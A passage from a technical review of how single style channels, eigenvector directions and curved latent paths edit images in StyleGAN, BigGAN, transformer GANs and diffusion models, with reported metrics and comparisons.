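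A channel can act on one region without having a clear meaning. Wu and colleagues examined the five highest-scoring channels for each of nine regions of the face picture and judged 37 of the 45 (82%) to be meaningful. When they extended this to the top 20 per region, they judged 103 of 180 (57%) to be meaningful, so we can't assume that most of the 1,871 channels control something a person would name. The judgements are also subjective, and some of the channels they counted may do similar things.

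The best channels are very specific. Separate channels control how much of the ear shows, its shape, and whether it has an earring. In bedroom images, one channel changes the style of the bed cover and another adds pillows.

### Finding channels from a few examples

The second search starts from pictures that share an attribute, such as grey hair. Let μᵖ and σᵖ be the mean and standard deviation of each style number over all generated pictures. For each example e, the program computes how unusual its styles are:

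δᵉ = (sᵉ − μᵖ) / σᵖ.

It then takes the mean μᵉ and standard deviation σᵉ of these values over the examples, and ranks each channel u by

θᵤ = |μᵉᵤ| / σᵉᵤ.

A channel has a high θ if the examples all differ from the average picture in the same way. If grey-haired faces average 2 on a channel, θ is 4 when their standard deviation is 0.5 and 1 when it is 2.

Wu and colleagues started with the 40 CelebA attributes and removed 14 that were poorly represented, too subjective or close to the normal state of a face. For each of the other 26, they took 1,000 strong examples and inspected the 30 channels with the highest θ. They found at least one controlling channel for 16 attributes, and for 14 of these it was the top-ranked channel. Grey hair had one controlling channel, and a fringe had eight, which produced different hairstyles.

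The figure of 16 is slightly high, because the supplement marks the earring channel as entangled with gender, and the hat channel changes only the size of a hat.

Wu and colleagues found no single channel for ten attributes, including "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". They found separate channels for wrinkles, glasses and grey hair, which are all associated with age, so making a face younger means changing several channels together. This search also missed a channel for arched eyebrows and one for bushy eyebrows, both of which the gradient search found.

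The search still worked when Wu and colleagues used far fewer examples for sideburns, smiling and grey hair, the three attributes they tried. They found a known controlling channel among the top five more than 92% of the time when they used 20 examples and considered only the channels that act on the relevant region. InterFaceGAN needs about 10,000 positive and 10,000 negative examples for each direction. The search with 10 to 30 examples needs no classifier or negative examples, though a person has to choose the pictures and check the channels.

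That check is necessary because θ measures association. If grey-haired people in the examples often wear glasses, a glasses channel can rank highly without affecting hair.

Later work has used single channels in other generators and found more cases where one channel is not enough. Igaue, Correia-Caeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions*, trained StyleGAN2 on macaque faces and found style channels that correspond to movements of the mouth and eyes. *Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels* (2023) reports that changing a whole attribute often requires several channels from different layers, and that it is difficult to choose how many to change and by how much. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Attribute-specific Control Units in StyleGAN for Fine-grained Image Manipulation*, had to change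 feature maps as well as styles to add a full beard.

### Attribute Dependency

Wu and colleagues also introduced a measure of an edit's side effects, called Attribute Dependency (AD). An edit aims at a target attribute t, and classifiers score the picture for t and for k other attributes before and after it. If Δlᵢ is the change in classifier i's raw score and σ(lᵢ) is the usual spread of that score, then

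mean-AD = E[(1/k) Σ_{i≠t} |Δlᵢ| / σ(lᵢ)].

A second version, max-AD, uses the largest of the k changes in place of their average. Lower values are better for both.

The comparison covers gender, grey hair and lipstick, because single channels, GANSpace and InterFaceGAN all have controls for them. For each of 3,000 pictures, Wu and colleagues adjusted the strength of each edit until the classifier's score for the target attribute had changed by a set amount, from a quarter of its usual spread up to the full spread. This prevents a method from looking cleaner just by making weaker edits, which was possible in several earlier comparisons. They also changed only StyleGAN2's random noise in some pictures, to measure how much the classifiers' scores vary when the face stays the same.

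Single channels had the lowest mean-AD and max-AD for all three attributes at every strength. They also caused the smallest change in a face-recognition network's description of the person. In the example pictures, InterFaceGAN's grey-hair edit added wrinkles, and GANSpace's lipstick edit lightened the face.

Correlations the classifiers learned also affect AD. For example, an edit that makes a face more feminine can reach the target lipstick score with less lipstick. A gender classifier may also respond to lipstick, so even an edit that changes only lipstick could have an AD above zero. These errors affect all three methods, and they seem unlikely to explain StyleSpace's lead, because it also appears in the pictures and the face-recognition test.

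The choice of attributes is a bigger limitation. The comparison covers three attributes that each have a controlling channel, and none of the ten for which Wu and colleagues found no such channel. It shows that a single channel gives a cleaner edit where one exists. For ageing a face, we would need to compare GANSpace and InterFaceGAN with a combination of channels.

### Borrowing the style of one part

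Before StyleSpace, Collins, Bala and colleagues used style numbers for local edits in *Editing in Style* (2020). Their method copies one part, such as the eyes, from a generated reference picture to a target. It finds the parts without a segmentation network, by grouping grid positions with similar activations. In a layer of 32 × 32 cells, the groups matched eyes, noses and mouths in faces, and beds, pillows and windows in bedrooms. A person then named the groups, which took minutes.

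For each channel c, they calculated M_c, the share of the channel's squared activation that falls within the chosen part. The new style is

s_new = s_target + q_c (s_reference − s_target),

where q_c runs from 0 (keep the target's style) to 1 (copy the reference's). The program sets q_c to 1 for the channel with the highest M_c, then for the next, and so on. It stops when the total of 1 − M_c, the estimated effect on the rest of the picture, reaches a limit, and it ignores channels whose M_c is 0.1 or less.

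Most of the change stayed within the chosen part. Edits to the eyes and mouth were very local, but changing the nose also slightly altered the rest of the face, and changing a bed sometimes altered the picture on the wall. The method works even when the two images have different viewpoints, because it copies styles rather than pixels.

FID rose from 4.4 to 5.4 for faces and from 2.8 to 4.5 for bedrooms. For faces, pasting feature maps from one picture into the other also gave an FID of 5.4, but Collins and colleagues found the results visibly less realistic. FID is therefore a poor guide to the quality of these edits.

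Collins and colleagues may change many channels at once to copy everything about a mouth, while in StyleSpace, Wu and colleagues look for one channel that changes only the smile or only the lipstick.

### Style channels and dissected units

A style channel and a unit found by dissection are closely related, since both involve one feature map. GAN dissection labels a unit by how well its activation overlaps an object, then tests its effect by ablation or insertion. The gradient search measures a channel's effect from the start, because the gradient is how much the picture changes as the channel changes.

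Dissection can add a door at a chosen place by overwriting a few cells of a feature map. A style number multiplies the whole map, so the user can't choose where the edit acts. The effect can still be local. For example, if a map is active only around the mouth, scaling it changes little elsewhere.

Setting a style number to zero removes the feature map from the next convolution everywhere, which is almost the same as ablating the unit over the whole picture. One difference is that StyleGAN2 then rescales each output of the convolution. As *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* explains, it divides the output's weights by

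σⱼ = √(Σ_{i,k} (sᵢ wᵢⱼₖ)²),

where i runs over the input channels and k over the positions of the 3 × 3 neighbourhood. Changing one style therefore slightly changes the influence of all the others. If 512 channels contribute equally and we make one of them ten times stronger, the influence of the others falls by about 8%.

Bau and colleagues usually needed about 20 units to remove an object, whereas one style channel can turn hair grey. This doesn't show that StyleGAN2 is more neatly organised than Progressive GAN, because removing every tree from a scene is also a larger change than recolouring existing hair.

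### Photographs: close copies edit badly

The freedom that makes single-channel edits possible also makes real photographs harder to edit naturally. To edit a photograph, a program must first find a code that reproduces it, a step called inversion. Wu and colleagues searched for codes in W, W+ and S separately. S reproduced photographs most accurately, followed by W+ and then W. When they applied the same edits to the recovered codes, the order was reversed, with W giving the most natural results and S the least.

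A single w normally sets all the style numbers, so a search in S can reach combinations that did not occur in training and use them to copy a photograph's details. The copy looks right but may stop looking right after an edit. A single-channel edit to a generated picture also produces such a combination, but it does less harm, probably because it changes only one number out of thousands.

In *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021) call this the distortion-editability trade-off. To demonstrate it, they generated a picture of a car from a known w and inverted it into an extended version of W+, which gave a code for nearly the same picture. The same edits worked on the original w but warped the car when applied to the recovered code.

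Their encoder, e4e, keeps its codes close to W. It outputs one w plus a small offset for each later layer, so the layers' codes remain similar, and its training pushes each code towards the values that the mapping network normally produces. This makes the reconstructions slightly less accurate, but the edits look better.

As a different compromise, Wu and colleagues trained an encoder to estimate s from a photograph and then improved the estimate with 50 search steps, instead of the few thousand a full search takes. These steps removed the compression artifacts from the encoder's reconstructions and still allowed clean edits to smiles, lipstick and gaze direction.

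Other methods recover the lost detail outside the style code. PTI, from *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images* (2021), fine-tunes the generator around a code in W, and *MambaStyle* adds a feature map at the ninth layer. *Revisiting Latent Space of GAN Inversion for Real Image Editing* (2023) also uses feature maps, but combines them with a code in Z, where edits damage the image less.

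### Explaining a classifier with style channels

StylEx, from *Explaining in Style* (2021), uses style channels to explain why an image classifier chose one label over another. For a cat-or-dog classifier, it might show that larger pupils make "cat" less likely. An ordinary generator may not draw the details a classifier relies on, so StylEx trains a new StyleGAN2 together with an encoder. The generator receives the classifier's output for each training picture, and an extra loss penalises differences between the classifier's outputs for the original and the reconstruction.

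A search called AttFind then selects the channels:

1. Take pictures that the classifier does not assign to class y.
2. Move each style number up and down in every picture, and record the change in the classifier's score for y.
3. Select the channel and direction with the largest average increase.
4. Set aside the pictures in which that change had a large effect, and repeat with the rest.

In the user study, people saw two animations of one channel's effect, then chose which of two new animations showed the same channel, so guessing would be right half the time. For the cat-or-dog classifier, they were right 93% of the time with StylEx and 65% with channels chosen from an ordinary StyleGAN2 using Wu and colleagues' θ. They also did better with StylEx for the classifiers of perceived gender (96% versus 78%) and age (98% versus 85%), but almost the same for diseased leaves (92% versus 91%).

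A second test measured how often changing up to ten channels reversed the classifier's decision on 1,000 pictures:

| Classifier | AttFind, StylEx | AttFind, ordinary StyleGAN2 | θ, ordinary StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Age of a face | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Gender of a face | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
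| Wild cat species | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

For faces, nearly all of the improvement comes from the search method. Both searches used an ordinary StyleGAN2, but θ selects channels that correlate with a label, while AttFind selects channels that change the classifier's score. This gives AttFind an advantage, because the test measures the same kind of effect. For retinal images, the improvement came from the special training, since without it the generator produced only healthy eyes.

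Changing ten channels is too little to turn most cats into dogs, but changing 40 reversed the classifier's decision in 94% of pictures. These edits show what the classifier responds to, which may differ from what actually distinguishes the classes. If the classifier is more likely to label a face as old when it has glasses, StylEx will select a glasses channel, and a user can then see that the classifier relies on glasses.

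## Whether a direction means the same thing for every image

A StyleSpace edit changes the same style number in every picture, and GANSpace and SeFa also use the same directions for every picture. All these methods rely on a vector having roughly the same effect on any starting picture. GANSpace's wrinkle edit is one reason to doubt this, because it aged adults but barely changed children. Another is that, as Karras and colleagues describe, a picture partway along a straight line between two latent vectors can contain a feature that is absent at both ends.

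Researchers test whether a direction means the same thing for every image by comparing the effect of a small step along it at different points in latent space.

### Measuring an edit at one point

For a small step of size ε along a direction v of length one,

G(z + εv) ≈ G(z) + εJv,

where J is the generator's Jacobian at z. The squared size of the change, relative to the size of the step, is

‖Jv‖² = vᵀJᵀJv.

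By the same argument as in SeFa, the top eigenvectors of JᵀJ are the strongest edits, but here for one particular picture.

SeFa is the special case that ignores every layer after the first. If F stands for those later layers, then G(z) = F(Az + b), and the chain rule gives J = J_F A. Therefore

JᵀJ = Aᵀ(J_FᵀJ_F)A.

Replacing the middle part with the identity matrix leaves SeFa's AᵀA. SeFa therefore gives the same directions for every image, because A, unlike J_F, does not depend on the image.

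A direction can have different effects on different images. A made-up generator takes two latent numbers, z₁ and z₂, and outputs a single pixel with brightness z₁z₂, so its Jacobian is J = (z₂, z₁). At z = (1, 0), raising z₂ brightens the pixel. At (−1, 0), raising z₂ darkens it. At (0, 1), raising z₂ has no effect, and the strongest direction is along z₁.

JᵀJ is the same at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), although the same step has opposite effects at those two points. It measures how much an edit changes a picture, but not what kind of change it makes. Two pictures with similar JᵀJ may therefore respond differently to the same edit, so someone also has to look at the pictures.

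### Following the strongest direction

If the strongest direction were the same everywhere, following it would trace a straight line. Ramesh, Choi and LeCun (2018), in *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement*, tried this with a simple procedure:

1. Compute JᵀJ at the current z and take its k-th eigenvector.
2. Reverse the eigenvector if it points back the way the path came.
3. If a smoother path is wanted, average it with the previous direction.
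4. Take a small step and repeat, up to 2,000 times.

The paths were curved. One small GAN had three latent variables and generated white shapes that varied in type, size, angle and position. Along its first path, a square shrank, turned into a heart, grew again and began to rotate. The path changed several properties overall, but only one or two in any stretch.

In 64 × 64 pixel images of faces, the effect of the first eigenvector depended on the starting face. It changed the angle of the head for one face, gender for another, hair length for a third and hair colour for a fourth. But the paths for different eigenvectors from the same face tended to change different attributes.

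Part of this inconsistency may come from the ranking. If turning the head and changing the hair are almost equally strong edits, a slight difference between two faces can swap their order, even if both directions still work. When the two eigenvalues are very close, the eigenvectors can also mix the two edits. The face results show that "the first direction" doesn't make the same edit on every face, but they don't rule out a fixed direction that turns every head.

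Ramesh and colleagues also trained new GANs with a penalty that aligns the leading eigenvectors with the axes of Z, so that changing one latent number follows one eigenvector. To test the result, they changed one property of a shape and checked whether a classifier could identify that property from the change in the code. Their GAN scored 92.3 out of 100, compared with 73.5 for InfoGAN, an earlier design that trains some latent numbers to be recoverable from the picture. The latent numbers did not fully separate the properties, and in one face generator three neighbouring numbers all affected smiling.

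*Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to want this alignment. It proves that disentanglement is equivalent to two conditions on the generating network, one of which is that the eigenvectors of JᵀJ lie along the latent axes.

### How few directions matter

Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, measured JᵀJ at many points in larger generators. They replaced pixel differences with LPIPS, which is closer to how people judge similarity, and called the resulting matrix H. The table gives the number of directions needed to reach 99% of the sum of H's eigenvalues, followed by two scores for how well H agrees between pictures:

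| Generator and code | Numbers in the code | Directions for 99% | Agreement, log scale | Agreement, linear scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN, noise and class | 256 | 10 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Progressive GAN faces, Z | 512 | 57 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| StyleGAN2 faces, Z | 512 | 7 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| StyleGAN2 faces, W | 512 | 153 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| StyleGAN2 cats, W | 512 | 23 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

Most directions therefore have little effect on the picture. This is easy to miss when trying random directions, because the squared effect of a random direction is a weighted average of all the eigenvalues. Wang and Ponce show that the variance of this average is only 2/(n + 2) of the variance among the eigenvalues, where n is the length of the code. For BigGAN, whose code has 256 numbers, that is less than 1%. Random directions thus seem about equally strong, even though each one mixes hundreds of stronger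 and weaker edits.

To score agreement, they took the eigenvectors uᵢ from one picture and calculated how strongly each one changes a second picture, uᵢᵀH′uᵢ, where H′ is the second picture's matrix. They then correlated these values with the eigenvalues of H′. A correlation near 1 means that the directions that strongly change one picture also strongly change the other.

Wang and Ponce conclude from the log-scale scores that latent space is much the same everywhere. The eigenvalues span five to ten orders of magnitude, so the log scale gives the difference between a weak and an extremely weak direction as much weight as the difference between a strong and a moderate one. Someone editing images cares mainly about the strong directions, which dominate the linear scale, and agreement on that scale is lower for most of the generators.

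The score also depends on how unequal the eigenvalues are. If all directions were equally strong in every picture, H would be the same everywhere, but the eigenvalues would have no variation to correlate. Some generators still had high scores after the researchers randomly shuffled their weights, so a high score alone doesn't show that training produced a consistent set of controls.

They therefore asked people what they saw. In each trial, participants looked at five pictures edited along one direction and rated how similar the changes were, from 1 to 9. The study had 185 participants and covered four generators:

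| Directions | Participants who saw a change | Similarity across pictures | Difficulty of describing the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten eigenvectors | 93.5% | 6.72 | 4.91 |
| Random, at right angles to the top 15 | 89.8% | 6.42 | 4.82 |
| Bottom ten eigenvectors | 48.5% | 6.12 | 5.69 |

Steps along the top eigenvectors produced visible changes even though they were five to ten times shorter than the others, which is impressive. But these changes were only slightly more consistent than those from the random directions, and no easier to describe. The eigenvalues are a good guide to how strong an edit is, but a weaker guide to whether it has one clear meaning.

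### Why SeFa's shortcut can work

SeFa assumes that later layers amplify the same directions as the first. Wang and Ponce tested this in BigGAN by taking the eigenvectors for an early layer and measuring how much later layers amplified them. The early layer's top directions remained among the strongest through to the final image, but not in a copy of BigGAN with shuffled weights. Training had therefore aligned the layers, which supports SeFa's assumption for BigGAN but doesn't guarantee that it holds for other designs.

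Voynov and Babenko's learned directions also lie mostly among the strong directions. In Progressive GAN, each direction that people had named was closely aligned with one to three eigenvectors, all from the top 60. Removing the components outside the top 60 eigenvectors from two of these directions barely changed their effect.

The removed part consists of weak directions, which barely change the picture when added to an edit. Two vectors can therefore point in quite different directions and still make the same edit, so the angle between them is a poor test of whether they mean the same thing. This may help explain why InterFaceGAN's age and glasses directions in W were still entangled even though they were perpendicular.

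### Local directions in StyleGAN

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Not Escape From the Manifold*, use the Jacobian of just StyleGAN2's mapping network, which turns z into w. At a given z, they find the perpendicular directions in W along which w moves furthest when z changes slightly, and call these the local basis. This is equivalent to running GANSpace on codes from a tiny neighbourhood instead of the whole of W. The computation takes about 0.05 seconds per picture on an ordinary graphics card.

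They also built a curved version, which divides an edit into short steps. After each step, it computes a new local basis and continues along the direction closest to the previous one.

To compare these paths with GANSpace and SeFa, Choi and colleagues edited 10,000 faces by each of several distances and calculated FID. The fixed directions did well for short edits, but for longer ones their FID rose sharply and the faces became distorted. Local directions kept the FID much lower at those distances. They suggest that a fixed direction soon leaves the region of W that the mapping network normally produces, while a local direction stays closer to it.

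To see whether the edits kept their meaning, they also compared example pictures. They took edits selected in GANSpace, kept the same layers, and replaced each component with the most similar local direction. At high strength, GANSpace's glasses edit also raised the head, while the local version did not.

Another example used a fixed direction for "old" that came from a text description. Following this direction in a straight line only added wrinkles before the face broke down. Curved paths that took the local direction closest to the fixed one at each step gave a wider variety of old faces. This fits the StyleSpace finding that making a face older or younger takes several changes at once.

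They then measured how much the local basis varies between faces. For each face, they took the space spanned by its top k directions, then calculated the angles between these spaces. Faces with nearby codes had very similar spaces. Two random faces had much less similar spaces, though these were still more similar than spaces spanned by random directions. GANSpace's components were closer to a typical face's local basis than another random face's basis was, so they are a reasonable compromise across faces, although each face's own local basis fits it better.

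Choi and colleagues conclude that W is warped, although Wang and Ponce found strong agreement there. Choi and colleagues looked at which codes the mapping network produces near a point, while Wang and Ponce looked at how strongly the image responds to changes in w. They can both be right if the mapping network bends the space and the layers after it respond fairly evenly. The lower log-scale agreement in StyleGAN2's Z, where H includes the mapping network, fits this explanation.

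An edit can also keep its meaning when it leaves the usual region of W. Single-channel StyleSpace edits almost always leave that region, and they are among the cleanest known.

### Penalising interactions between directions

A direction has the same effect everywhere only if moving along other directions doesn't alter that effect. Peebles, Peebles and colleagues (2020), in *The Hessian Penalty*, turned this into something a program can minimise. For one output of the generator, the mixed second derivative

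Hᵢⱼ = ∂²G / ∂zᵢ∂zⱼ

measures how much the effect of zᵢ changes when zⱼ changes. (This H is a matrix of second derivatives for one output, unlike Wang and Ponce's.) In the one-pixel generator, where brightness is z₁z₂, H₁₂ is 1. If brightness were z₁² + z₂², H₁₂ would be 0, because the value of z₂ would make no difference to the effect of changing z₁.

The penalty is the sum of Hᵢⱼ² over all pairs with i ≠ j. Computing every pair would be slow, so the method uses random vectors v whose entries are all 1 or −1:

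Var(vᵀHv) = 2 Σ_{i≠j} Hᵢⱼ².

The entries on the diagonal contribute the same amount for every v, since 1² = (−1)², so only the mixed terms make the result vary. For the one-pixel generator, vᵀHv is 2 when the two signs match and −2 when they differ. The variance is 4, which equals 2 × (1² + 1²). Each vᵀHv needs only three runs of the generator:

vᵀHv ≈ [G(z + εv) − 2G(z) + G(z − εv)] / ε².

To find directions in a trained BigGAN, Peebles and colleagues started with a random set of perpendicular directions, as many as there are numbers in z. They shifted random latent vectors along these directions, calculated the penalty for interactions between the directions, and adjusted the directions to reduce it. They kept the generator frozen and used no second network.

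The method found directions for zoom, rotation and colour when run separately on golden retrievers and churches. In an example with six dogs, its rotation direction kept the dogs facing the same way as one another as they turned, while Voynov and Babenko's did not. Extreme zooms still changed the background. Some single coordinates of BigGAN's input vector z also controlled lighting and colour better than any learned direction.

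Wang and Ponce compared their eigenvectors with the directions that Peebles and colleagues had trained. The top ten eigenvectors accounted for at least 95% of the squared length of all but one of the directions reported as interpretable. For the other directions, the average was about 10%. Computing the eigenvectors at a single point took 12 seconds, whereas training the directions on the same graphics card took 50 rounds of 40 minutes each.

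The penalty cannot reach zero for many ordinary edits. If all the mixed derivatives were zero everywhere, each pixel would be a sum of separate contributions, one from each latent number. This is impossible for a ball that can change both colour and position, because a new colour alters a given pixel only if the ball is there, so colour and position have to interact. The penalty also favours consistent effects without ensuring that each one is simple. For example, a direction that always changes pose and hair colour together might have no interactions with other directions.

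Peebles and colleagues also used the penalty to retrain Progressive GAN. After retraining on a mixture of shoe photographs and outline drawings, one latent number switched between the two, though FID worsened from 14.0 to 17.3. In scenes with two objects whose colours varied independently, one number still controlled both colours. A related method, *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation* (2021), uses first derivatives to train the generator so that different latent numbers cause perpendicular changes in its output.

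### Learning curved paths

Instead of making the effects of straight directions more consistent, a program can let the direction vary. Tzelepis, Tzimiropoulos and Patras (2021), in *WarpedGANSpace*, define each edit by a landscape over latent space,

f(z) = Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γᵢ‖z − sᵢ‖²).

Each term is a hill or a hollow centred on sᵢ, with height αᵢ and a width that depends on γᵢ. The hills and hollows come in pairs of equal height and depth. The edit moves z uphill, along ∇f(z)/‖∇f(z)‖, so different images can move in different directions. If γ is very small, the hills and hollows become so wide that the slope points the same way everywhere, and the path is straight.

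Training follows Voynov and Babenko's method. With curved paths instead of straight directions, the reconstructor's accuracy rose from 90% to 99.3% on Progressive GAN and from 85% to 92.6% on BigGAN, which shows only that the edits are easier to tell apart.

For a better test, Tzelepis and colleagues moved 100 faces the same distance in latent space with each method and used trained networks to measure the results. The share in the table is the intended attribute's part of the total correlation with six measurements, including the person's identity. The range is how far the attribute moved:

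| Attribute | Share: curved | Share: straight, learned | Share: GANSpace | Range: curved | Range: straight, learned | Range: GANSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head turn | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 43.7° | 18.9° | 17.7° |
| Nod | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 22.5° | 8.3° | 7.5° |
| Smile | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Hair | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Race (skin colour) | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

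Curved paths more than doubled the range of head movements and were at least as clean as the learned straight directions on four of the five attributes. On race, they were slightly less clean and moved the score less than half as far.

Some of the improvement may come from finding directions that change the image more, rather than from the curves, because equal distances in latent space can cause very different amounts of change. Replacing each curved path with a straight line in its average direction would show how much the bending contributes. *ContraCLIP* keeps the curved paths but trains each one to match the contrast between two sentences, so a user can choose the path's meaning in advance.

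Curved paths may bring little benefit for simpler edits. Jahanian and colleagues learned paths in BigGAN's latent space that imitate operations such as zooming and shifting, by making G(z + αw) resemble an edited copy of G(z). They also trained a neural network to follow a curved path one small step at a time. The curved path came closer to the requested zoom and the straight path gave more realistic pictures, but the overall results were similar.

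Jahanian and colleagues used small steps because of a problem with the formula z + αF(z), where F chooses a direction for each image. If two steps of size α must reach the same place as one step of size 2α, F has to give the same direction after the first step as before it. They conclude that F can't depend on z. But the argument shows only that the direction stays the same along each path, so two images on different paths could still need different directions.

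### How far an edit can go

Even a direction with a consistent meaning stops working when pushed far enough. When Jahanian and colleagues zoomed in on a Persian cat, the cat grew at first and then stopped growing. Shifts moved the most common position of an object's centre from the middle to between 30% and 70% of the way across the picture. Pictures became unrealistic when shifted vertically by more than 150 pixels or zoomed by more than a factor of eight. The rotation edit did not turn a pizza at any strength.

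The same colour direction changed some classes of object more than others. A redness edit recoloured jellyfish but left goldfinches yellow, and another edit turned red sports cars blue but left fire engines red. Sports cars come in many colours, while nearly all fire engines are red, which suggests that an edit works best where the training photographs vary.

To test this, the researchers chose 100 random ImageNet classes for each edit. For each class, they measured how much a property varied in the real photographs and how far the edit could move it. The table gives the correlation between the two:

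| Path | Brightness | Sideways shift | Vertical shift | Zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Curved | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The connection is moderate. A correlation of 0.59 means variation in the photographs accounts for about 35% of the differences between classes, and a correlation of 0.28 means about 8%. The connection also holds for curved paths, so moving in a straight line can't be the only cause of the limits.

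Experiments that change the training data give the best evidence that the data cause some of these limits. Jahanian and colleagues trained a small GAN on handwritten digits and added shifted, zoomed and rotated copies to the training set. The same kinds of edit then came closer to their targets, and the digits kept their shape through larger edits. Training the direction and the generator together improved the results further. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, none of the versions worked, and joint training did worst.

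Generators can sometimes produce images unlike any in their training data. StyleGAN could make faces green, although its training set had no green faces, because it can change colour separately from structure. The limits therefore depend on the generator's design as well as on the training photographs.

*GAN "Steerability" without optimization* computes shift and zoom edits directly from the first layer's weights. It also finds a natural end point for an edit, the furthest it can go without damaging the picture. Repeating a step can lead to such a point if the step depends on the current code. For example, suppose each step replaces z with Mz + q. If M shrinks every vector, the codes converge to (I − M)⁻¹q. If z is a single number that starts at 0, with M = 0.5 and q = 1, it becomes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. Repeatedly adding a fixed vector has no such end point, so the user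 has to judge when to stop.

### Where a fixed direction is good enough

A fixed direction works best when the edit is short and the direction is one of those that change the picture most. These directions often control viewpoint and layout. In BigGAN they are similar enough across pictures that averaging H over 5 to 50 points usually finds them. A fixed direction is less reliable for long edits in StyleGAN's W, where the local directions differ from face to face, and for attributes such as age that combine several changes.

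When an edit fails on a particular image, either the vector is wrong for that image or the generator can't produce the result. A local direction or a curved path can fix the first problem, as it did for GANSpace's glasses edit, but not the second. If BigGAN never learned to generate a blue fire engine, no path through its latent space will lead to one, and only different training is likely to help.

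## The same methods on transformer GANs and diffusion models

Progressive GAN, BigGAN and StyleGAN all generate images with convolutions and were trained with a discriminator. The units and directions found in them may result from these shared features, or they may appear in any network that learns to generate images. To find out, researchers have tried some of the same methods on a GAN without convolutions and on diffusion models.

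A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each of many steps, using a network that estimates the noise in the current picture. The starting noise is about as large as the picture, and the network computes new activations at every step, so there is no single short code comparable to a vector in StyleGAN's W to analyze.

### GANs in 2026

*One-Step is Enough* (2024) attributes the shift from GANs to diffusion models partly to the steadier training of diffusion models, which makes them easier to enlarge. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, built a GAN that comes close to them. The table gives the FID of several generators on ImageNet pictures of 256 × 256 pixels:

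| Generator | Type | Network runs per picture | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | GAN | 1 | 6.95 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 1 | 2.30 |
| GAT-XL/2, the new design | GAN | 1 | 2.18 |
| MeanFlow-XL/2 | one-step flow model | 1 | 3.43 |
| DiT-XL/2 | diffusion | 500 | 2.27 |
| LightningDiT-XL/2 | diffusion | 500 | 1.35 |

StyleGAN-XL's FID overstates its quality because its discriminator uses networks trained on ImageNet, which lowers FID more than it improves the pictures. The best diffusion models still score better than any GAN, but GANs are much faster. On the same graphics card, GAT-XL/2 took 0.08 seconds per picture and DiT-XL/2 took 15.3 seconds.

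### A GAN made of transformer blocks

Each position in a transformer block can draw on every other position, while each position in a convolutional layer draws only on its neighbours. Hyun and colleagues built a generator from a stack of up to 28 transformer blocks. It produces a compressed picture on a 32 × 32 grid, which a separate decoder turns into pixels.

The design keeps several features of StyleGAN. The latent vector z has only 64 numbers, a small mapping network combines it with the class to make w, and w sets a scale for each channel in every block. GANSpace, which takes the principal components of a generator's activations, can therefore run on it without changes. Moving w along the top two components made the object smoothly larger or smaller. StyleCLIP, which uses a text description to guide edits, also worked.

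The evidence consists of example pictures. Hyun and colleagues did not measure side effects or ask people to judge the edits, and the GANSpace examples cover two components with one kind of effect. The examples show that a generator can have a usable direction without convolutions. We can't tell whether it needs the short code and the channel scales, because the new generator has both. The training pictures may matter too. Objects in ImageNet photographs vary a lot in size, and GANSpace also found a zoom component in BigGAN, which was trained on ImageNet as well.

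Another experiment in the same paper examined how layers differ in what they contribute to the image. GANSpace relies on these differences when it limits an edit to a few layers. In a first version of the generator, removing any one of the early blocks barely changed the image, and their activations were almost the same for different z's. An edit limited to those blocks would probably have done very little.

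Hyun and colleagues corrected this by taking a picture from the generator at four depths and training each one to resemble real photographs with added noise. The earliest picture gets the most noise, so only its coarse structure matters. After this training, the early blocks influenced the result most, apart from a jump at the last block. Convolutional generators start with a 4 × 4 grid, so their early layers can do little except set the layout. A transformer generator has the same grid at every depth, so it may need extra training to make its early layers set the layout and leave the detail to later ones.

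### A layer to edit in diffusion models

In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) edited a diffusion model's images by changing activations inside the network rather than the starting noise. Changing the starting noise tends to distort the picture or produce the wrong edit.

The models they studied use a U-Net, which shrinks the noisy picture to a small grid with many channels, then enlarges it again to produce the noise estimate. The activations at the narrowest layer, over all the steps, make up what they call h-space. In a face model with 256 × 256 pixels, this layer has 512 channels on an 8 × 8 grid, or 32,768 numbers, the same as the layer that GANPaint edits in Progressive GAN. But the diffusion model produces a new set at every step, so 1,000 steps give almost 33 million numbers.

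Kwon and colleagues also changed how an edit enters the picture. Leaving out random noise, each step computes

x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} P_t + D_t,

with P_t = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) ε) / √α_t and D_t = √(1 − α_{t−1}) ε.

Here x_t is the current noisy picture, ε is the network's noise estimate, and α_t rises towards 1 as the picture becomes cleaner. P_t is a guess at the finished picture, and D_t puts back most of the noise. Changing ε affects both terms, and the effects nearly cancel. For example, if α rises from 0.500 to 0.505 in one step, adding 1 to ε changes the P_t term by −0.711 and D_t by +0.704, a net change of only −0.007. If the edit affects only P_t, the picture changes by −0.711, about 100 times as much. The method therefore uses the edited estimate in P_t and the original one in D_t.

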